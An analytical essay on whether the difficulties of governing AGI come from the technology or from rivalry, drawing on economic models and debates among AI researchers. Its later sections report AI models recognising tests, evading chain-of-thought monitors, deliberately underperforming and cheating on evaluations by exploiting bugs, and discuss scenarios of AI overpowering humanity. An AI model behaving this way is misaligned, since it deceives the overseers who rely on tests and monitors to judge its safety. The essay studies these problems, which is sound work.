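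One objection is that competition has coincided with rising welfare and liberty for the past two centuries. Dafoe replies that this may have depended on industrial machines making human workers more productive, which meant powerful states needed educated and willing citizens. AI could reverse the trend if it replaces workers more than it helps them.

Competition could therefore make a difficulty look intrinsic when it is not. Suppose every army buys weapons that fire without human approval, only because waiting for approval would make them too slow to beat an enemy's. Designers could add an approval step if the armies trusted each other to keep it, but an observer might conclude that AI weapons are uncontrollable by nature.

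Competition can select only among designs that engineers know how to build. An army could not get a fast weapon with perfect judgement just by wanting one more than its enemies did. Dafoe also points out that researchers had the basic ideas for training neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. Once computing was cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, so somebody would probably have found the ideas anyway. If he is right, we would probably have opaque neural networks even without a race between companies or states.

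A difficulty caused by rivalry can persist after the rivalry ends. Even if laboratories had chosen neural networks only because they were in a hurry, the networks would still be opaque after the hurry ended. Whether an agreement would remove a difficulty therefore depends on what sustains it now, which may have little to do with how it started.

### Choosing to build something else

Aguirre objects to treating AGI as inevitable. He argues that its danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program could excel at designing drugs but do little else, or answer expert questions on many subjects but act only when asked. He calls such systems Tool AI and thinks people could keep control of them if engineers made them more controllable as they became more capable. If he is right, much of the difficulty of governing AGI comes from a particular design, and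 developers could choose a different one.

Strictly speaking, choosing Tool AI means deciding not to build AGI, rather than building a safer type of it. Tool AI therefore does not refute claims about what every AGI would be like.

Developers might also want AGI even if they had no rivals. Aguirre lists fear of competitors among their motives, but also the hope of curing all diseases and reversing ageing, and the money companies could save by automating human labour in a world economy that produces about $100 trillion a year. A company with no competitors would save at least as much on wages, and it might keep more of the savings because nobody could undercut its prices. People would also still want cures under a world government, which would have no rival states.

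Aguirre answers that tools could deliver the benefits without AGI. If a collection of tools could do nearly everything AGI could, for about the same price, a world without rivals could give up AGI fairly easily. But if the tools needed thousands of skilled people to operate them, their owners would always have a reason to replace those people with something more autonomous.

A developer may also be unable to keep autonomy out of a general system. Programmers can add it with a scaffold, which is code around a model that gives it memory, tools and the ability to act. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticized the claim, noting that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not checked whether the agents copied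 existing code. They still accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. Customers may therefore turn a capable general model into an agent even if the company sells it as a tool.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) challenge the assumption that AI is unusually hard to govern and reject the habit of treating it as a separate species that might become superintelligent. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. Narayanan has compared the likely scale of AI's effects to that of the industrial revolution.

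Their argument is mainly about speed. In his keynote, Narayanan divides the path from an AI model to its economic effects into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, some people start to use the products, and organisations rearrange themselves to get the full benefit. He expects the last stage to take decades, because it did with electricity. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators, which did not work well. They took 40 years to learn to lay out the whole factory around the assembly line, which also meant changing how they hired and trained workers.

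If AI spreads this slowly, governing it would lack much of its supposed intrinsic difficulty. Legislators would have decades to respond to its effects on work, and Collingridge's dilemma would be less severe because problems would show up at the first firms to reorganise before most others had followed. There would also be less reason for some of the rivalry. Narayanan strongly disagrees that the first country to reach an AI capability milestone will collect the economic rewards, since those depend on how the rest of its economy adapts.

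He also offers evidence that today's agents are not ready for many jobs. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70 per cent accuracy might always succeed on the same 70 per cent of tasks, or it might fail at any task 30 per cent of the time. A hospital could use the first agent for those tasks, but could hardly use the second. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined measured this difference.

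This unreliability supports the prediction of slow adoption, at least for now, though Narayanan hopes that reliability will improve. It is also a difficulty in its own right, because a careful developer with no rivals would still struggle to govern a system that fails without warning.

In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson called the essay one of the wisest he had read about AI, but asked what would follow if it were wrong. He accepted its account of the economy, where unemployment was still below 5 per cent, but worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. He thought AI differed from earlier technologies because it develops abilities that even its makers do not foresee, and that this could justify extraordinary government action.

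Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 that they make different arguments about jobs and about misuse. Slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not need to reorganise a workplace. For misuse, they rely on resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any human have been free to download for years, and they became mainly a tool for defenders. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon with advice from an AI must still obtain materials and equipment, and governments can watch for that. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change may be rough for schools, hospitals and power grids, which are poorly defended now.

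Kapoor and Narayanan are more worried about attempts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no similar physical bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. A government determined to prevent the spread would have to license models, restrict access to them, and add more controls as capabilities advanced. AI would then have something like the politics that Winner saw in the bomb. Kapoor and Narayanan think bad policy would cause this, and that the technology doesn't require it.

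By July, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity makes the future unlike the past. The main candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes it seriously but denies that it would automatically lead to superintelligence or a transformed economy. A new drug, for example, may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, however clever its designer. He thinks a future in which AI systems own and run companies would be dystopian even if the systems did what people wanted, and that societies should use policy to prevent it. Societies may be able to do that, but if Dafoe is right about competition, a country that refuses to hand its companies over to AI will be under pressure from countries that agree to.

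The case for normality is strongest for harms that come from the ordinary use of AI at work. For misuse, it depends on whether societies can become resilient enough. Slow adoption would not protect against a system that does damage from inside the laboratory that built it, because no customer would have to adopt it first.

### A working definition

From here on, a difficulty is intrinsic to a technology if it would remain even if the actors' interests were aligned and they fully trusted one another. The actors are the developers, the governments and the public they affect. We exclude AI systems because assuming that an AI's interests matched ours would assume away the problem of controlling it. We also exclude criminals and terrorists because they would not join any agreement.

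An intrinsic difficulty, in this sense, can be temporary. The opacity of neural networks is intrinsic today because engineers could not interpret the weights even if they trusted each other completely, but it would stop being a difficulty if they learned how. The missing approval step in the armies' weapons is not intrinsic, because trust would let the designers restore it.

The definition also covers some failures that we would not normally blame on a technology. Dafoe notes that libraries could offer every out-of-copyright book free in digital form, and that someone was willing to scan them all, but Congress failed to update the law. Legislators can be slow even when nearly everyone would gain. With AGI, this slowness counts as an intrinsic difficulty only to the extent that the technology makes it more harmful, for instance by changing faster than legislators can write rules for it.

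Trust would reduce many difficulties without eliminating them. Even after a long pause, for example, engineers might lack a reliable test for deceptive models. Only the part that remained would be intrinsic, and one way to estimate it is to imagine a world with a single developer.

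## Two thought experiments: one developer, and perfect control

In the first thought experiment, only one organisation in the world can build AGI. It never has to skip a test to stay ahead, so any problems that remain must have causes other than competition between developers. In the second, developers compete as they do today, but every AI system does exactly what its owner wants, which rules out uncontrollable AI as the cause of whatever still goes wrong.

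Neither world is likely to exist, but imagining them is useful because people who disagree about how to govern AGI often disagree about what would happen in one of them.

### The planner's benchmark

Economists often remove rivalry from a problem by imagining a social planner, a single decision-maker who runs the whole economy and counts everyone's gains and losses. They can then compare what separate firms would do with what the planner would choose.

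In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this method to technologies such as generative AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous. If it is, a disaster strikes at some unknown date and harms society through every sector using the new technology. Only some of those sectors can then switch back to the old technology.

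The planner does not know whether the technology is dangerous but becomes more confident that it is safe with each year that passes without a disaster. In the main example, the chance that it is dangerous starts at 20 per cent, and if it is dangerous, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. The odds of danger start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and shrink by a factor of e^(−0.05t) after t years without a disaster. After 20 years the odds are about 0.09, a probability of about 8 per cent, and after 40 years the probability is about 3 per cent.

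The planner switches a sector to the new technology when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (everything lost from then on if the sector is stuck)

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, and λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster occurs if it is. The chance that a sector cannot switch back, η, is one half in the example. The harm ranges from one to five times what a sector produces with the new technology. The harm grows as the technology improves, because an AI that writes better also writes better propaganda.

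With these numbers the planner is very patient. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the last sectors switch after about 40 years. If it improves 1.8 points faster, they switch after almost 60. The planner waits longer in the second case because a faster-improving technology can do more harm, and its benefits stretch so far into the future that a few years' delay hardly reduces their total.

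Firms are less patient, because each counts only the part of the harm that falls on itself. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by setting a firm's own loss to the square root of society's, so a firm in the most dangerous sector counts about 2.2 of the 5 units of harm. Their formula implies that this firm switches roughly 12 years too early with the slower-improving technology and almost 19 years too early with the faster one. Firms may also switch in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which would then be among the first to adopt it.

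This gap arises because firms hurry when other people will bear most of the harm. Rivalry does not cause it, since each sector in the model has only one firm. A company that was the only developer of AGI would have the same reason to hurry. The planner's benchmark therefore goes further than a world with one developer, because it removes selfishness as well as rivals.

Some danger remains even under the planner. With the slower-improving technology, a disaster has a little over a 2 per cent chance of striking after every sector has switched, and half of the sectors are then stuck. No agreement could remove this risk, because the planner already controls every sector.

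Waiting helps the planner because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, however few sectors use the technology. They acknowledge that early use might instead teach people how to use it safely, or might increase the risk. We might learn little about AGI's dangers from ten years without a disaster if nobody built AGI in that time. A lone developer would have to learn from research, so the value of its extra time depends on how well that research goes.

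### How much risk a planner would accept

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for economic growth. His model covers only the decision a single, well-meaning developer would face. It leaves out markets and rivals, so it has no gap between what a planner would choose and what a market would produce.

In Jones's simplest model, AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. The planner decides how long to run it. Running it is worthwhile as long as the growth rate divided by the risk, here 10, exceeds the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life for an average American today at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of about 6. The planner therefore starts the AI, and turns it off once people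 are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, growth divided by risk is only 5, and the planner never starts. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

How long the planner runs the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling a rich person's consumption adds as much to their wellbeing as doubling a poor person's. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing can't rise above a certain ceiling, however rich people get, and the planner stops after four and a half years, accepting a 4 per cent risk.

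In Jones's second model, the planner risks extinction only once, on first using the AI. The table shows the largest risk the planner would accept, first if AI only raises growth to 10 per cent a year, and then if it also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average instead of 100.

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
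| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because extra years of life don't become less valuable as people gain more of them, the way extra money does. A planner who thinks AI could double people's lifespans would develop it despite a one-in-four chance that it would kill everyone, even without pressure from competitors.

Many people would find this reckless. The planner treats a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and Jones notes that many people instinctively disagree. He also points out that poor people have more to gain from growth than rich people, so they should be more willing to gamble. A lone developer would still have to decide whose attitude to risk should count.

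Jones also leaves out safety research, which might make it worth waiting for the AI to become safer rather than accepting the current risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* extends his work to decisions about pausing, and a correction to its code in August 2025 showed that a pause is optimal in some cases.

### Dangers with and without rivals

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He describes four ways this could happen in a world like ours, where the police cannot stop every crime, nobody can reliably enforce global agreements, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too.

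Two of these dangers depend on having many decision-makers. In "worse global warming", the climate is so sensitive to greenhouse gases that the Earth warms by 15 or 20 degrees. No single driver or factory does noticeable harm, but together they ruin the planet. One person who controlled everybody's emissions and wanted to survive would cut them. In "safe first strike", two nuclear powers each know that whoever attacks first will escape almost unharmed, so each may attack out of fear of the other. If there were only one power, it would have no rival to fear and so would not have this reason to attack.

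In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment turns the planet into an exotic form of matter, even though everyone had good reason to think the experiment was safe. Bostrom stipulates that a disaster of this type must come from "bad luck, not coordination failure". The people responsible would have gone ahead even if perfectly coordinated, so eliminating rivalry would not make the world safer from it.

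Mistakes of this kind do happen, though so far on a smaller scale. Before the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954, scientists calculated that the bomb would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would not contribute to the explosion. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Longer study might have caught the error, but nobody knew there was one to look for.

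The remaining danger is Bostrom's "easy nukes", a scenario in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never do it, but a few hundred among billions might, and each could destroy a city. Even a world government would have to find all of them in time. It might try to keep the method secret, but Bostrom expects other scientists to rediscover it. Having a single AGI developer would help against such people only while that developer could prevent theft and nobody else worked out how to build the same thing.

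Some of the people building AGI say that it could kill everyone, so it does not look harmless as the physics experiment does. A better comparison is a case Bostrom calls "Castle Bravissimo". Suppose the leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, had calculated a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere and end all life. Suppose also that ten more years of study would have settled whether it would. They would presumably have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. If the atmosphere had then caught fire, physics and rivalry would together have caused the disaster.

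A lone developer of AGI would be like the Manhattan Project without a race against Hitler. It would know there was something to check and could spend ten years checking it. But Bostrom stipulates that ten years would be enough, and nobody can promise that for AGI.

### If every system obeyed its owner

Perfect control would prevent disasters in which AI acts against its owner's wishes, but it would not improve the owner's intentions. An obedient AI would help a terrorist make a weapon or a frightened government plan a first strike. If its owner asked for a physics experiment, it could also design one with a hidden flaw.

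OpenAI's founders had hoped that a developer with good intentions could build AGI before anyone else and keep it safe. In *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?*, the economist Joshua Gans concluded that this plan would fail even if a safe version of AGI were possible and cheap, and some investors were willing to give up profits to fund any such project that at least paid for itself.

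He starts from the fact that some customers would pay extra for an unrestricted AGI, one without the limits that protect other people. In an example with invented numbers, 60 out of 100 customers would pay 4 for either version, and the other 40 would pay 4 for the safe version but 10 for the unrestricted one. A developer that sells only the safe version can earn 100 × 4 = 400, while one that sells both can earn 60 × 4 + 40 × 10 = 640. If AGI costs 500 to develop, only the developer that sells both can afford to build it.

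Even when both can afford it, the for-profit company has more to gain and will spend more to be first, so Gans expects it to win the race. If the well-meaning developer wins by luck, it may keep the company out of the market, but only if the company could not recover its costs against a competitor. Gans thinks the company probably could. Competition would then force the company to lower the price of its unrestricted AGI, and more people would use it. In the published version of his model, *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, a well-meaning developer could limit the use of unrestricted AGI only by losing a prohibitive amount of money, so it does not try to win the race.

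This result depends on the project having to pay for itself and on unrestricted AGI being legal. A government could subsidise safe AGI or ban unrestricted AGI, and Gans concludes that safety would need a global, government-run effort. The model is more persuasive as an argument that solving the technical problem is not enough. Engineers in the model have made safe AGI possible, but harmful AGI still reaches customers because they want it and someone profits from selling it.

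Having only one developer would not necessarily help either. With the market to itself, the for-profit company would sell both versions, while the well-meaning developer would sell only the safe one. The developer's goals matter more here than the number of developers, as they did for the impatient firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

### When every company's AI is loyal

In 2021, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano debated whether AI systems that each serve their own company could together cause human extinction. In one of Critch's stories, companies hand more and more of their management to AI. The automated companies trade mainly with each other and grow very fast. They gradually use up resources that people need but machines do not, such as drinking water, and no single company is clearly responsible.

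Christiano replied that the story would not end this way if each system were well aligned with the people it worked for. By the end, shareholders cannot collect profits from companies they still own on paper, so the systems have evidently stopped serving them. People in the story accept less reliable systems because those systems are more capable, and better alignment methods would spare them that choice. In his view, cooperation helps people solve problems, as do better information and better institutions, and a failure to cooperate is always a failure to solve some other problem.

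Critch accepted much of this and said that people need to be good at both cooperation and alignment. But he expected companies to use AI as soon as it was reliable enough to give their own shareholders an advantage. Keeping the whole economy safe for people would require much higher reliability, and no company gains by meeting that standard alone. He also thought that AI systems' coordination problems would differ in kind from people's, while Christiano expected them to be very similar.

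Critch and Christiano seem to disagree partly about what "aligned" means. If it means only that a system carries out its instructions, everything in Critch's story could happen, because each company could keep ordering its AI to grow. If it means that a system looks after its owner's real interests, the system would warn its owner that the water was running out. Christiano is probably right that owners with such systems would not be taken by surprise.

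But people can see a social dilemma coming and still be stuck in it, like the drivers in Eugene. A company whose AI warned it about the water would still lose business if it cut back alone. Loyal AI systems might help the companies negotiate a limit and check that everyone kept to it. That would make cooperation easier, but the companies would still have an ordinary cooperation problem to solve.

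### Whether one careful project would be enough

By 2011, some writers on AI safety had argued that people making a single careful, centralised effort, with plenty of time, could very probably avoid an accidental AI disaster, because they could give up any approach that looked too dangerous and choose a safer one. An arms race might not leave time for this. Everyone would share the risk of an accident, while most of the benefits would go to whoever finished first.

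Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are much more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding would kill everyone, whoever built it. The hopeful view depends on four premises, and they reject only some of them.

1. **The project would spend its extra time on safety.** A project run for everyone's benefit probably would. A company with no competitors might prefer to start earning money. Yudkowsky and Soares can grant this premise, because they doubt that good intentions would be enough.

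2. **A dangerous approach would look dangerous in time.** Nobody can give up an approach because of a danger they have not noticed. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that developers grow AI systems through training and do not choose what the systems end up wanting. A system may behave well while it is weak and differently once it has the power to do as it likes.

3. **A safer approach exists, and people could find it.** Yudkowsky and Soares do not say that safe superintelligence is impossible for ever. They think that researchers are nowhere near knowing how to build it, so a few extra years would not be enough.

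4. **The project could survive its mistakes.** Engineers normally learn from failures, and a patient developer could learn a great deal from the failures of weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system able to overpower humanity differs from the weaker ones in exactly the respect that matters. They compare it to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot fetch back for repairs after launch.

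The fourth premise is probably the hardest to settle, because the only evidence anyone can safely collect comes from weaker systems, and people dispute how far it applies to stronger ones.

The two sides agree more than they first appear to. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt to the race, so they also think rivalry makes things worse and time is valuable. They could accept most of the hopeful view if giving up dangerous approaches can include not building superintelligence at all. Their disagreement is about whether a careful project would succeed if it took ten extra years and then went ahead with improved versions of today's methods. On the hopeful view it probably would, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it would almost certainly fail.

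### Why shares of blame need not add up

Even someone who knew every relevant probability might be unable to say what percentage of the danger comes from rivalry and what percentage from the control problem. All the numbers in the next two tables are invented. They give the chance of a disaster, which includes war and tyranny as well as loss of control.

| | Control problem unsolved | Control problem solved |
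|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | 20% | 2% |
| No rivalry | 5% | 1% |

Ending rivalry alone would cut the risk from 20 to 5 per cent, a reduction of 15 points. Solving the control problem alone would cut it from 20 to 2 per cent, a reduction of 18. These reductions add up to 33 points, but doing both would cut the risk by only 19. In this world, most disasters need both a system that is hard to control and a developer too rushed to be careful. Either remedy alone would prevent those disasters, so adding the reductions counts them twice.

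| | Control problem unsolved | Control problem solved |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | 20% | 18% |
| No rivalry | 18% | 2% |

Here each remedy lowers the risk by only 2 points by itself, but together they lower it by 18. Either problem alone is enough to cause most of the disasters. A lone developer can still lose control of its system, and rivals with perfectly obedient systems can still use them to fight a war. Applying either remedy raises the other's effect from 2 points to 16, but someone who tried only one would see the risk barely change and might wrongly conclude that the remedy was useless.

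Much of the debate is about which table is closer to the truth. The hopeful view of a single careful project implies a low number in the bottom left cell, while Yudkowsky and Soares would put a very high one there. Christiano's reply to Critch suggests a fairly low number in the top right cell, and Critch's story suggests a higher one. Anyone who accepts both Critch's story and the pessimistic view of a lone developer should expect neither remedy to help much on its own.

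A standard way to make the shares add up is to average what each remedy saves when it comes first and when it comes second. Game theorists call these averages Shapley values. When disasters need both causes, ending rivalry saves 15 points if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, for an average of 8. Solving the control problem saves 18 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, for an average of 11. The two averages add up to the 19 points that both remedies save together. But when either cause is enough, each remedy gets a share of 9 points, even though a government that adopted only one would save 2. It is more useful to ask how much a remedy would save given what people have already done about the other problem.

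Real remedies would also be incomplete, so it can be worth pursuing both, even where either would be enough if it worked perfectly. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent, disasters need both causes, and each remedy only half works. One remedy would cut the risk to about 10 per cent, and both would cut it to about 5. Some people argue that we need only one, since a world that could enforce a ban on AGI would not have to control it, and one that could control AGI would have little need of a ban. That may be true of perfect remedies.

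### Rivalry and power inside a single developer

People within a single developer may still compete with each other. A manager who reports a safety problem may lose the project to a colleague who promises to finish on time. The people in charge may also not trust each other. In late 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, for a lack of candour. According to press reports quoted by Gans, the company's leaders spent about 40 minutes on a call asking the board for examples, but the board refused, citing legal reasons. Within weeks OpenAI had a new board.

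A project can also continue after its rival is gone. Many Manhattan Project scientists had justified their work by the danger that Germany would get the bomb first, but as Bostrom points out, they continued after Germany was defeated. This suggests that people may find new reasons to finish a project when the original reason disappears, although it is an imperfect example of a developer without enemies because the United States was still at war with Japan.

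Even in a world with one developer, some problems therefore come from rivalry between colleagues and from the developer ignoring the harm it does to others, rather than from the technology itself.

Putting one developer in charge is also dangerous, especially if its systems obey perfectly, because whoever gave the orders would have enormous power and no rival could stop them. Some people trust leading AI researchers to use such power well, or think that a person with nothing left to compete for would become more generous. Others would rather give it to a committee that reports to the public. Bostrom's remedies raise the same worry, since a police force able to catch every would-be bomber could also be used to find every dissident.

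The 1 per cent risk in the bottom right cell of the first table rests on the assumption that whoever holds this power will use it well. Suppose the risk is actually 15 per cent, because the lone owner of an obedient AGI might well become a tyrant. With the control problem solved, ending rivalry would then raise the risk from 2 to 15 per cent. Anyone who finds 15 per cent plausible has a reason to want more than one developer, even if competition makes them all a little less careful.

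## Difficulties a single developer would still face

A sole developer of AGI with good intentions, plenty of money and no deadline would still have to decide whether each new model was safe to use. It might misjudge a model's goals or capabilities. The technology might improve faster than the developer could study it, and the first serious mistake might be irreversible. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on each of these worries, and some of it suggests that haste is more to blame than the technology.

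### Reading a model's aims from its behaviour

Developers judge a model mostly by giving it tasks and watching what it does. This method fails if the model behaves differently in tests and in use. Volkswagen once sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced the fumes only during the test. Engineers programmed this deliberately, but an AI model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. Training rewards a model for what it does in situations its developers set up, so a model that behaves well only in those situations can earn the same reward as one that behaves well everywhere.

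A model that behaves well only in tests must be able to tell tests from real use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common, and warned that pre-release tests could therefore miss dangerous abilities. More recently, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, observed that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

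This does not show that Sol behaves worse when it fails to recognise a test. If testers knew which results had been influenced by the model recognising a test, they could exclude them. But a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it, and testers could not identify those cases from good behaviour alone.

Developers therefore also use other AI models to search the model's chain of thought for signs of trouble. This is the series of intermediate steps that today's leading models write out before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, Sol's successor, reports that this monitoring has become harder because Astra has more control than Sol over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. According to the trade publication Forkast, Sol scored 16.1 per cent for this kind of control and Astra scored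 60.9 per cent. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded, including when it deliberately did badly on tests.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. They don't show how often Astra would do so without being told to. The company also found no evidence of reasoning concealed inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text.

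Astra's other results were better than Sol's. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, it received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that the monitors missed more of its misbehaviour. Suppose Sol had misbehaved 100 times and the monitors had caught 80 cases. They would catch 40 cases from Astra if it misbehaved 50 times and they were as good as before, or if it misbehaved 100 times and they caught only 40 per cent.

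OpenAI also has results from separate tests in which Astra did better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope of its task. Some real improvement therefore seems likely, but the flags alone cannot show how much.

Rivalry may account for some of the lost visibility into models' reasoning. Forkast links the loss to a design called recurrent depth, in which a model runs its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything, so more of the work can happen outside the written steps. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

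Such a standard would be an agreement among rivals, and it could prevent the outcome these experts fear if everyone followed it. To that extent, the problem is a social dilemma. A lone developer might still want the new design if it made models cheaper to run, but could do without it.

Readable reasoning would not be enough, though, because the written steps are a product of training and may leave out whatever actually leads a model to act as it does. To check them against the model's internal workings, engineers would have to interpret its weights, which they cannot yet do reliably. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit alignment beyond the chain of thought. A developer with no rivals would need them just as much, so this difficulty currently comes from the technology itself, although haste makes it worse.

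### Measuring what a model can do

A model's abilities should be easier to measure than its aims. METR gives models software tasks and estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model that completes most one-hour tasks, half of the four-hour tasks and few of the sixteen-hour ones has a time horizon of about four hours.

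In June 2026, METR published three very different estimates for Sol because the result depended on how it scored the many attempts in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
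|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of these rules is obviously right. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes the model could not have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could. Leaving the attempts out avoids both assumptions but left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

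METR regarded none of the three figures as robust, and 270 hours is well beyond the range in which it trusts its set of tasks. It still judged, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and from the long-term trend, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. A failed measurement like this would matter more for a model close to a dangerous threshold.

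A patient developer could fix part of this, because the low ceiling on today's tests is mostly due to limited money and haste. Suppose METR wanted 20 new tasks of 270 hours each and had three people do every task to measure how long it takes. That would take 16,200 hours of skilled work, or about eight years for one person and seven weeks for sixty. A large laboratory could pay for that, but in a race it might have another model ready before it finished the tests for the last one.

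Commercial secrecy also hinders outside testing. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR adds that nobody can tell from ordinary pre-release testing whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, because this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A sole developer would have that access and fewer trade secrets to keep from outside testers.

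Cheating by models on tests is harder to blame on rivalry between developers. With more time, testers could repair bugs and write clearer rules, but a more capable model may find bugs that they missed. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, where work is messier. Longer and more realistic tests would narrow the gap. For current models, then, measurement looks hard mainly because evaluators are short of time and access. Removing rivals will help less once models are better than test writers at finding loopholes.

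### Time to learn

Even good tests take time, and governments have to make rules while researchers are still collecting results. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities improve quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess. Policymakers may entrench rules that do not work by acting early, or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting for conclusive evidence.

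Their own report shows how soon an assessment may need rechecking. It covers evidence published before December 2025 and concludes that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control. In September 2026, seven months after the report was published, OpenAI released Astra. According to the company, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. That is still some way from a loss of control, but it gave anyone relying on the report's conclusion good reason to check it again.

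A single developer could finish studying one model before training the next, which would remove the part of the dilemma caused by fast development. Evidence about some effects would still accumulate slowly. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken people's critical thinking, and nobody can observe the effect of ten years' reliance in one year. As with Acemoglu and Lensman's planner, waiting is useful only if people learn something in the meantime.

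Automated AI research could make the time for learning much shorter still. Better algorithms let a developer train a more capable model on the same computers, and that model can then help find better algorithms. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this loop would lead to "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up even without more researchers or computers.

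The existence of the loop does not guarantee it. Each discovery may make the next one harder to find, so AI could contribute more to research every year while progress slowed down. In their model, acceleration requires that

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources devoted to research have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last term at about 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For progress to accelerate by itself, the middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research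 about 15 per cent more productive.

They have almost no direct evidence on that middle term, so they estimate it roughly from Anthropic's Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. To reach 15 per cent a point, the gain would have to be more than ninefold.

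The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions. Any speedup in engineering also raises total research output by a smaller factor, since research needs other inputs, such as computing time for experiments. On this evidence, AI research is not yet accelerating itself.

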